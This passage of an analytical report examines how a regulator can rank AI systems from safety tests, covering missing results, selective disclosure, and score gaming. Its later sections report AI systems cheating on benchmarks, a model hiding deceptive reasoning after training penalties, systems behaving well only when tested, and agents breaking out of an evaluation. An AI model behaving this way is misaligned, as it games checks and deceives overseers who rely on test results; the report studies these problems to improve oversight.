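The number of undiscovered types of failure is harder to estimate than their combined probability. Anne Chao's formula from ecology estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) types remain unseen, where f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. If 12 types were seen once and six were seen twice, the estimate is at least 12 unseen types. There is no similar upper limit, because there could be any number of very rare types. The estimate also depends on how finely the regulator divides failures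 into types, and it doesn't measure how severe the unseen ones are.

A regulator that has found no failures can still apply the method to a system's other behaviour. *STADS* (2018) does this for fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to look for software errors. The tester can count the different paths the tested software takes through its code, for example, and estimate how likely the next input is to produce a new one. This bounds the chance that the next input reveals a new error, provided that such an error would show up as new behaviour. For an AI agent, the regulator might count sequences of tool calls.

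### Why directed testing breaks the estimate

All of this assumes that reports are independent draws from the same source, and that this source is the one the regulator cares about. But safety testers deliberately look where they expect trouble, and when an attack partly works, they try variations on it.

A fuzzer that learns from earlier inputs becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, so its early results are a poor guide to its later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and develop estimators that account for it in fuzzing. A human team that changes its strategy after every meeting would be harder to model.

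Routine record-keeping can also push the estimate to either extreme. Suppose testers find ten types of failure in a system. If they repeat each one to confirm it, no type appears exactly once in their records, and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. If they instead delete duplicates, every type appears once, and the estimate for the same system is 100%.

The regulator therefore needs a random sample of real use, perhaps from a limited release, alongside its directed tests. Directed tests are better at finding rare and severe failures, while the random sample shows how much of ordinary use those tests have missed. The random sample also misses some harms, because people rarely report those they don't recognise. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn that a list of known bugs is not enough, since the method requires the number of users who encountered each one.

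### Measurements that would settle the question

The coverage condition has two unknowns, R and u, and a regulator could measure both better than anyone has so far.

A study could estimate R by testing many systems on every hazard that has a test, then hiding one hazard at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The size of the prediction errors, especially for pairs of systems with similar scores on the other hazards, would show what value of R to allow for. The study would need far more than seven or 18 models. Two unrelated tests will typically show a correlation anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 in a sample of seven models, and between about −0.2 and 0.2 in a sample of 100. The study should also use several scorers and leave out models that someone has deliberately made unsafe.

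Hazards that already have tests may be more alike than those that don't. Whenever researchers build a test for a new hazard, the regulator should therefore run it on systems it has already ranked, before developers can prepare for it, and record how often the new results reverse the order of two systems. This is the most direct check on whether past rankings predicted anything beyond the tests they were based on.

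To estimate u, it could take a random sample of real requests, count how often each hazard comes up, and ask experts how much harm a failure would do. Hazards too rare to appear in the sample would need separate estimates. It could then check the result against incident reports. Li, Fung and colleagues note that nobody has validated the agent benchmarks this way. If untested hazards had 15% of the weight, A's one-point lead would be secure as long as R was below 5.7 points.

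## What should a missing test result count for?

C's developer hasn't reported a result for hazard 3. The true rate could be anything from 0 to 20%, and C can rank first or last depending on which rate the regulator assumes.

C's blank may be deliberate, but statisticians often treat such gaps as accidents. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023), which deals with missing scores on capability benchmarks, attributes them to things like the cost of running large models. Economists studied deliberate silence in the early 1980s and first concluded that it shouldn't last.

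### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. They know the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any claim after the sale, so the seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so gives the true number.

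The same reasoning applies to C. Suppose there are many developers in C's position, with rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and the regulator scores each blank at the average rate of the developers who left it blank. If only those with rates below 2% report, the rest average 11%, so everyone between 2% and 11% would do better to report. Once they do, the rest average 15.5%, so developers with rates up to 15.5% report too. This continues until only a developer with a rate of 20% has nothing to gain from reporting. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students deciding whether to reveal their grades, and proves that no other outcome is stable.

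Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar theorem about a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that such models could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator. The buyer's best attitude is what he calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is very bad. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer should assume that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. If C's developer could report only two results and chose 2% and 3%, the regulator should assume that the rate on hazard 3 is at least 3%. (This assumes that results on the three hazards are independent and equally informative about safety, which is doubtful.)

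Unravelling requires that reports are truthful and cost nothing, and that the regulator knows the developer has a result. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when the buyer can't.

### When the developer may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, which Smith sets out, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

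Let q be the chance that C's developer never ran the test. A developer with a result reports it if the rate is below some threshold T and otherwise hides it. When the regulator sees a blank, it may be dealing with a developer that has no result, whose true rate averages 10%, or with one that is hiding a rate between T and 20%. The average over both groups is

[10q + (1 − q) × (20 − T)/20 × (20 + T)/2] / [q + (1 − q) × (20 − T)/20].

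A developer whose rate is exactly T gains nothing either way, so this average must equal T. Solving for T gives

T = 20/(1 + √q).

| Chance that the developer ran no test | What a blank counts as, and the rate above which developers hide | Share of developers with a result who hide it | Share of silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | none | none |
| 1% | 18.2% | 9% | 90% |
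| 20% | 13.8% | 31% | 55% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 41% | 29% |

If the regulator is sure the developer ran the test, every developer reports the result, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. If there is a 50% chance that nobody ran it, developers hide every rate above 11.7%, and the regulator treats a missing result as a rate of 11.7%. This slightly penalizes an honest developer with no result, whose true rate averages 10%, and greatly benefits one hiding a rate of 20%.

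On these assumptions, a blank counts for more than 10% unless the regulator is certain that nobody ran the test. C's overall average is then above 5%, which puts it last. But C did well on the other two hazards, so the regulator might reasonably doubt that its rate on the third is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

Developers can also stay silent when reporting takes effort, such as staff time or a security review. According to Smith, if every developer has a result and the effort of reporting it is equivalent to c percentage points, developers hide rates above (20 − 2c)%. When c is 1, they hide only rates above 18%, and when c is 10, nobody reports.

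### Three rules for a blank

A regulator can announce in advance how it will score a missing result, instead of working out what each one means. If a missing result counts as a failure rate of v, a developer scores better by withholding any rate above v.

| Rule for a blank | C's blank counts as | C's overall average | Order | C's developer withholds rates above | Average gain from running the test |
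|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 2.5% | 2.5% | C, A, B | 2.5% | 0.2 points |
| Fill in the average of A and B | 7.5% | 4.2% | A, C, B | 7.5% | 1.4 points |
| Fill in the ceiling | 20% | 8.3% | A, B, C | never withholds | 10 points |

The last column compares C's score on hazard 3 with and without the test, assuming C's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20% and its developer reports only favorable results. Skipping missing results gives a developer hardly any reason to run a test it hasn't already run.

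Only the ceiling, which is what maximin assumes, never rewards withholding. This holds for an average score, but not for a ranking by regret.

Filling in missing results with the average of the reported ones can lead developers to stop reporting. Suppose many developers with rates spread evenly up to 20% all report, so the average is 10%. Next time, those above 10% withhold their results, and the average of the reported results falls to 5%. Those above 5% then withhold, and so on until almost nobody reports. This reverse unravelling happens because the regulator bases its estimate on the developers who reported, whereas a sceptical regulator would base it on those who didn't.

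Scoring blanks at the ceiling penalizes developers who couldn't run the test. Once every developer with a result reports it, the only blanks left are from developers who have none. Their rates average 10%, but the regulator scores them at 20%. If C's developer couldn't run the test, the regulator's best estimate of C's overall average is 5%, the same as B's, but it publishes 8.3%. The regulator will be tempted to use the lower estimate instead, but if developers expect that, they will start hiding results again.

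The regulator could choose a figure slightly below the ceiling. In this example, each point below it brings an untested developer's score one point closer to what it deserves, but lets another 5% of developers with results hide them. At 18%, one in ten developers with results would hide them, and an untested developer's score would be eight points worse than it deserves instead of ten. A harsh score does little damage if it only leads to an early inspection, but it could keep a small company that couldn't afford the test out of the market.

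Excusing a missing test result helps if developers with bad results can't use the same excuse. If a regulator released a test last week, it knows that nobody could have run it before then, so it can ignore results missing from earlier reports without rewarding anyone for hiding them. If a developer says a test was too expensive, the regulator can't safely excuse the missing result without evidence that the developer never ran the test.

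C's developer could also offer a warranty that compensates anyone harmed by a failure on hazard 3. Grossman considers sellers whose quality nobody can verify but whose products visibly break down. In that case, buyers who dislike risk should distrust any seller who offers less than a full warranty. A warranty might work for bad financial advice, but no company could pay for the harm from a nerve agent attack, and victims might never trace the attack to the system.

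### Offering more than one way to qualify

A licensing regulator could instead offer a separate route for developers who lack a result. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies when this works. Its main example is American college admissions. Some applicants take both the SAT and the ACT and report only the better score. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject anyone with a missing score, and everyone would report both scores. The problem arises because some applicants have no second score to report.

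They call a rule truthful if leaving out a result never improves the outcome. If f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, this means that

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

whenever x′ is the record x with some results removed. They show that the decision-maker loses nothing by using only truthful rules. For any rule that people can exploit, there is a truthful one that gives everybody the outcome they would have got by exploiting it.

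By the same reasoning, filling in missing scores with a failure rate of 7.5% is equivalent to making every developer with a result report it and then counting every rate above 7.5% as 7.5%. Few regulators would choose this rule if it were described that way, because it treats a system that fails 8% of the time like one that fails 20% of the time.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove that every truthful rule amounts to a list of routes. Each route requires certain tests, ignores all others, and rejects any applicant missing a required result. The rule accepts an applicant if at least one route does. For example, a regulator could license a system that fails at most 6% of the time on all three tested hazards, or one that fails at most 3% of the time on hazards 1 and 2, whatever its result on hazard 3.

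C would qualify by the second route, but so would a system with the same two results and a hidden rate of 20% on hazard 3. The regulator should therefore open that route only if it is willing to license everyone who could use it. In one of their examples, the best rule accepts applicants who report only a high score on the first test but rejects those who report only a high score on the second, because accepting the second group would also let in people hiding a low score on the first test. The rule therefore rejects some good applicants.

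Finding the best rule is a standard problem if the decision-maker knows how common each record is and how often it deserves acceptance. The method treats records as points in a network and divides them into accepted and rejected groups to minimize the total loss from mistakes. Unbreakable links between records prevent it from accepting a shortened record while rejecting the full one. The method can overfit when data are scarce, so the researchers also developed simpler ones. A version of logistic regression in which reporting another result can only help did best in their experiments when there were many results to consider.

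All of these methods learn from past cases in which people reported everything they had and somebody later established the right decision. Colleges may have such records. An AI regulator has few past systems to learn from and doesn't know which missing results developers withheld on purpose, so it would probably have to design the routes by judgement.

### What developers disclose

Several studies have measured how much developers leave out. In their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues scored developers' release reports and 183 later sources on how much detail they gave, from 0 for none to 3 for a result that readers could properly interpret. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each topic, while a developer's report scored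 0 on every topic it omitted.

The same developers also changed what they reported over time, which is harder to explain away. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

In a follow-up, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly on capability. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. A reported score may therefore depend on who reported it. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the safety pairs, compared with 15.1% of the agent pairs. That could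 mean outsiders check safety more often, or that developers publish few safety results of their own.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched for public information about 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of 240 safety entries. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published results from outside testing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Browser agents, which were among the most autonomous, lacked 64% of the safety entries, compared with 43% for chat agents.

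Staufer and colleagues record "None found" when they can't find information and "None" when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist, a distinction that a regulator also needs. They gave each of the 30 companies four weeks to correct its entries, but only four commented substantively, so most didn't use the opportunity to say which label applied.

A published safety section doesn't always contain a result, either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the Hugging Face website in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but those fields often contained only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content.

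Even the most forthcoming companies leave out details that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. For example, no report stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

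One of their cases shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no increase in dangerous knowledge. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's makers later ran the harder format they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

There is little sign that companies have since committed to publishing more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework, under which the company decides what to tell the government about a dangerous model and does not commit to publishing its test reports.

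A single figure can also hide half of the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test for dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. They found that few did so for models from 2024:

| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
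| OpenAI, o1 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | yes | no |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | no | yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | unclear | unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | no | brief |
| DeepSeek, V3 | no | no |

Suppose two systems both refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, but only one could give good instructions without its safeguards. Only that system becomes dangerous when somebody bypasses its safeguards, but a regulator that sees only the results with safeguards on would rank the two equally. The STREAM standard now treats reporting only those results as selective disclosure and asks developers to state which safeguards were on during a test.

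### Concealment, cost or no test?

The studies contain evidence for all three explanations for missing results. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies omit environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another interviewee mentioned a lack of staff. Developers lack reliable methods for assessing privacy and the working conditions of content moderators, so they may have no results to hide. There were too few interviews to show how common each reason is.

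Sometimes a developer clearly knows the information it leaves out. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't disclose a provider in 2025. OpenAI surely still knows who provides its computing, so it must have had another reason for leaving this out. With agents, it is more plausible that results are missing because the tests weren't done. Leon Staufer, who led the agent index, says that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent they have built on it.

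The model with untested developers also predicts that, when rates are spread evenly, the share of all developers who stay silent is √q. In SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases, 95% had no safety disclosure. For the model to fit, about 90% of the releases would need to have no test result (q ≈ 0.9). That may be true of minor releases. Alternatively, buyers and regulators may not penalize developers for a missing result, which would leave developers no reason to supply one.

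Smith also predicts that, for many common distributions, the share of companies that disclose doesn't depend on how good they are known to be. In the open-weight study, how much a model card discussed safety varied by developer and had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity. If Smith's result applies here, this suggests that developers differ in how much they test or in how burdensome reporting is for them, but it doesn't show that the more open developers make safer models.

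Better data could separate the explanations. The table gives three situations in which developers have true rates spread evenly from 0 to 20%:

| Situation | Share of developers who are silent | Highest published rate | Average true rate of silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have no result, and the rest report everything | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Half have no result, and the rest hide bad ones | 71% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
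| All have a result, but reporting costs the equivalent of 4.1 points | 41% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

The published results can show whether developers are withholding bad ones. If developers reported everything, there would be only a 4% chance of six independent results all falling below 11.7%. But the regulator must already know how high the true rates go, or it might conclude that developers are hiding bad results when their systems are actually safe.

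Testing some of the silent systems would show how high their rates go. It would also distinguish costly reporting, where the silent systems' rates average 15.9%, from a lack of results, where they average 11.7%. Distinguishing an average of 11.7% from one of 10% is much harder. The regulator would need about 90 accurate audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Missing results would be easier to interpret if developers registered each safety test before running it, because a registered test with no published result would stand out. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a registration, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

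The regulator could also require each developer to state whether it has a result, with a penalty for lying. The unravelling argument would then apply fully to those that say they have one. But if the regulator scored the rest at the average of 10%, a developer that expected to do worse than that would have a reason never to run the test.

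## How much can developers raise scores without making systems safer?

A developer that reports every result can still improve its scores by preparing for the tests. A's developer might publish its full record and still have reached both 1% failure rates through months of preparation for those two tests. The regulator can ignore preparation that changes a failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point, but if it changes the rate by five points, the ranking mostly reflects how hard each developer prepared.

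### Effort moves to what the tests measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that when an employer can easily measure only some of an employee's tasks, pay based on those tasks draws effort away from the others. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. In the paper's model, the AI system is the employee and its designer is the employer, but the same mathematics fits a developer facing a regulator.

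The developer divides a fixed amount of effort among several hazards, and extra effort on any one of them helps less and less. Hazard i has weight wᵢ for the public and weight rᵢ in the test score. The developer acts as if the weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a tested hazard, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an untested one,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the developer cares about the score instead of safety itself.

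Suppose the four hazards in the running example matter equally, the tests weight hazards 1 to 3 correctly, and safety on each hazard is the square root of the effort spent on it. Compared with a developer that cares only about safety, the results are:

| λ | Share of effort on hazard 4 | Safety on hazards 1 to 3 | Safety on hazard 4 | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | no change | no change | no change |
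| 0.5 | 8% | +11% | −45% | −3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | +15% | −88% | −11% |

In the middle row, the regulator sees an 11% improvement in a system that has become slightly less safe.

Wang and Huang prove that an untested hazard never gets more effort than would be best for the public, and gets less whenever the developer would put some effort into every hazard. A tested hazard can get too much effort even when the test weights it correctly, contrary to their claim that this happens exactly when the test overweights it. In the example, the tests weight hazards 1 to 3 correctly, but the developer still moves effort to them from hazard 4.

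Another proof in the paper concerns AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser. If every pair of tools can interact, an agent with 10 tools has 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and one with 100 tools has 5,050. An evaluator who writes five tests per tool covers 91% of them for the first agent and 10% for the second. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on tests grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. But the proof only counts what is untested, and many pairs may hardly matter, so it doesn't support the paper's further claim that gaming gets worse without limit.

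Wang and Huang present two other claims as conjectures. They suggest that above some threshold of capability, a system will put effort into making its behaviour harder to evaluate, and that a more capable system could then leave its users worse off. Their argument for the threshold is incomplete. They also state that better tests and better motives reinforce each other, but they give only an intuition for this.

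The proofs establish the direction in which developers shift effort, but not the amount. They also assume that work on one hazard doesn't reduce the others. In practice it may, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that this would weaken the effect without removing it. For example, if training a system to refuse weapons requests also makes it refuse fraud requests, a regulator with only a weapons test loses less by not testing for fraud.

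### Picking the best of many variants

Submitting many variants and keeping the best result raises a score without any preparation, for the same reason that the winner of a ranking tends to look safer than it is. If ten variants are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their true mean. For variants that all fail 5% of the time, the lowest measured failure rate is on average about:

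| Variants | Gain in standard deviations | Test with 1,000 trials | Test with 12,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.7% | 4.6% |

Testing ten variants therefore adds about a point on the shorter test and a third of a point on one as long as AILuminate's. Identical copies would gain less on a fixed set of prompts, because the same prompts are difficult for all of them.

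In practice the variants differ, so some of the winner's advantage is real. If their true failure rates have a standard deviation of τ and the test's errors have one of σ, the real share is

τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With 1,000 trials, σ is about 0.7 points. If τ is also 0.7 points, half of the advantage is real and half is luck. The winning score alone doesn't show how much of the advantage is real, but a retest on new prompts does, because the luck won't repeat.

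### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence on this tactic comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Its scores reflect users' votes, so they are not evidence about safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al.) tracked anonymous models on the site from January to March 2025 and found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

They then tried the tactic themselves. They entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.)

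In a published reply, Arena said that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The last point is correct. The margins were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. But the researchers wanted to demonstrate that noise, and it was enough to separate two copies of one model by several places in the ranking.

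Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree more about the size of the gain. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports Arena's smaller figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points.

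Arena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is reasonable if the aim is to win users' votes. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the variant with the lowest failure rate on three hazards may not be the safest on the fourth.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. For developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena instead planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The equivalent for a safety test would be to grade the chosen variant only on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

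### Training for the test

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained three versions of one model, changing only the share of training examples from Arena, and compared each version's answers with Llama 3.1 8B's on 500 Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
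|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. The gain was therefore narrow, though the model may really have become better at the kind of question Arena's users ask. Arena notes that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of live voters. This makes it weaker evidence about Arena's leaderboard, but it is still relevant to safety tests, many of which also use fixed prompts and an AI judge.

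The experiment shows what a developer could do, but developers may have done less in practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found only a slight advantage on the capability benchmarks they optimise for. However, *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two less reassuring cases. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the other case, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and used it to advertise its o3 model. The funding was kept quiet until o3's release, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise.

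A score can also rise because the system finds a loophole that the developer didn't intend it to use. In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST collected examples from capability tests. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models looking up a benchmark's answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. Other researchers made versions of common benchmarks that no system could solve without cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. NIST notes that loopholes like these penalise models that solve the tasks as the evaluator intended. On a test for dangerous abilities, they would instead penalise the models that look up the answers, by making them seem more dangerous than they are.

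### Asking developers to rank their own systems

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that publishes every entry but enters the same model several times. The paper assumes that votes follow the platform's statistical model exactly, so chance is the only source of error.

Each copy of a model gets its own votes, so it gives the developer another chance to come first by luck. It also adds an opponent for every other model, which can raise or lower scores, but only slightly when there are many models and votes. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy benefits any developer that has a reasonable chance, but no certainty, of coming first on a leaderboard it cares about. If ten developers have equally good models and one enters five copies instead of one, its chance of coming first rises from 10% to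 5/14, or about 36%.

They then simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true scores. One extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. Copies helped most on leaderboards with fewer than about 30 votes per pair of models, and for models with many close rivals. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

Under a proposed remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models without knowing how the votes will turn out. The platform then calculates scores as usual. If a model scores higher than a model its developer ranked above it, the platform lowers its score to the lowest score among the models ranked above it.

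For failure rates, the regulator would do the reverse and raise a rate to match the highest one ranked above it. Suppose a developer ranks three copies of a system before testing, and by chance they get 6%, 4% and 5%, in that order. All three then count as 6%. If the developer had ranked the second copy first, its best rate would have been 4%. After the adjustment, no copy can have a lower rate than the one ranked first. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, so entering three copies does no better on average than entering one.

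Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a developer gains at most a negligible amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This holds even if developers rank their own models badly. A small gain remains possible because a copy is also a new opponent for other models. In a test suite that scores each system separately, copies don't affect other systems' scores, so they would bring no advantage.

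Accuracy depends more on honest rankings. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in any score. But a developer might rank a free model above a better paid one to keep an unlucky result for the paid model from lowering the free model's score on a leaderboard for free models. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive. The platform can also ignore the developer's order for any two models whose margins of error don't overlap, so that a wrong ranking does no lasting damage. In the simulations, even the basic version was more accurate than the current method until the number of wrongly ordered pairs in developers' rankings roughly equaled the number of models.

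The guarantee depends on all entries arriving together. A developer that enters copies one at a time could watch the results and rank each new copy first until one scores well by chance. The mechanism also doesn't correct for a developer training its system for the test, because all the copies share that advantage.

### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about perplexity, a measure of capability that might be used to set a limit. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so more capable models tend to have lower perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models on it and use it to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record. Eight days later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's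 leaders wanted developers to agree on limits to AI's capability, with safeguards required before each step up. Under such a limit, a developer would want its models to look less capable.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published the company's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the first two are that developers can shift the number by changing how they put together the training or format the evaluation, and that the measure misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. The third is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

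oaoage relays figures that support the point about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss of 0.876 but scores 137, below o3's 149 at a loss of 0.902. If a limit applied only to loss, a developer could therefore keep making its models more capable, as the multitask model would predict. These models all came out before the proposal, so the figures don't show that anyone has gamed the measure. The claim that developers could easily shift the number still rests on argument alone.

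OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as using loss together with other measurements, and Anthropic also wants several measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers loss a good candidate for one of these measures.

### Evidence closer to safety tests

None of the experiments above measures how far a developer can lower a failure rate on a safety test. The clearest case of a company gaming a test of harm comes from outside AI. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test ended (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*).

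When OpenAI penalised a reasoning model during training for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and continued the behaviour. A regulator that counted deceptive statements would have recorded an improvement. No regulator's test was involved, but the case shows that training against a safety measure can improve the score without fixing the problem.

Safety scores might be easier to raise than capability scores. A chat system has to give a different correct answer to each question on a mathematics test, but it can pass most tests of harmful requests just by refusing. The higher score is deserved if the system learns to refuse such requests in general, but if it learns to refuse anything worded like the test, it may still answer the same requests in other words.

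A system may also adapt to testing on its own, without its developer's help. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI system that prefers to misbehave in real use, and an evaluator who rejects it after a single failure in 1,000 tests. If the system can't tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 requests. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it would misbehave about ten times in the next 10,000 uses. Testing therefore catches many such systems and limits how often the rest misbehave. But if real use often contains signs that a test never would, the system can behave well until it sees one, and pass no matter how many tests the evaluator adds. Systems already seek information about their tests. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated AI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reported in August 2026 that their main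 motive seemed to be learning how it was scored.

### How to measure the effect on safety tests

Researchers don't need any developer's cooperation to find out how much gaming is possible. They could repeat the Arena training experiment with an open model and a safety test, varying the share of the test's public prompts used in training. They could then measure failure rates on new prompts for the same hazard and on other hazards. If the model improved only on the public prompts, the gain would be gaming. If failures on other hazards increased, the experiment would also show how much safety was lost in raising the score.

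A regulator could estimate the effect of picking the best variant by asking each developer how many variants it had tested, then retesting the highest-scoring one on new prompts. The average change in score across many systems would show how much of the chosen variants' advantage was luck.

To measure what developers do in practice, a regulator needs to keep half of a test secret. It writes a set of prompts for one hazard, divides them at random, and publishes one half. A system built before publication should fail about equally often on both halves. If later systems do better on the public half, the difference estimates how much knowing those prompts raised their scores. Because both halves share a style, a developer could also learn that style and improve on the secret half without making its system safer for customers. To detect this, the regulator would need to compare the results with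 how the system performs on a sample of real requests about the same hazard.

In the running example, A's lead over B disappears if A's true failure rates on hazards 1 and 2 are 2.5% instead of 1%. If A fails 1% of the time on the public half and 2.5% on the secret half, the regulator needs about 1,200 independent prompts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on either hazard.

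## What can a regulator check, and at what cost?

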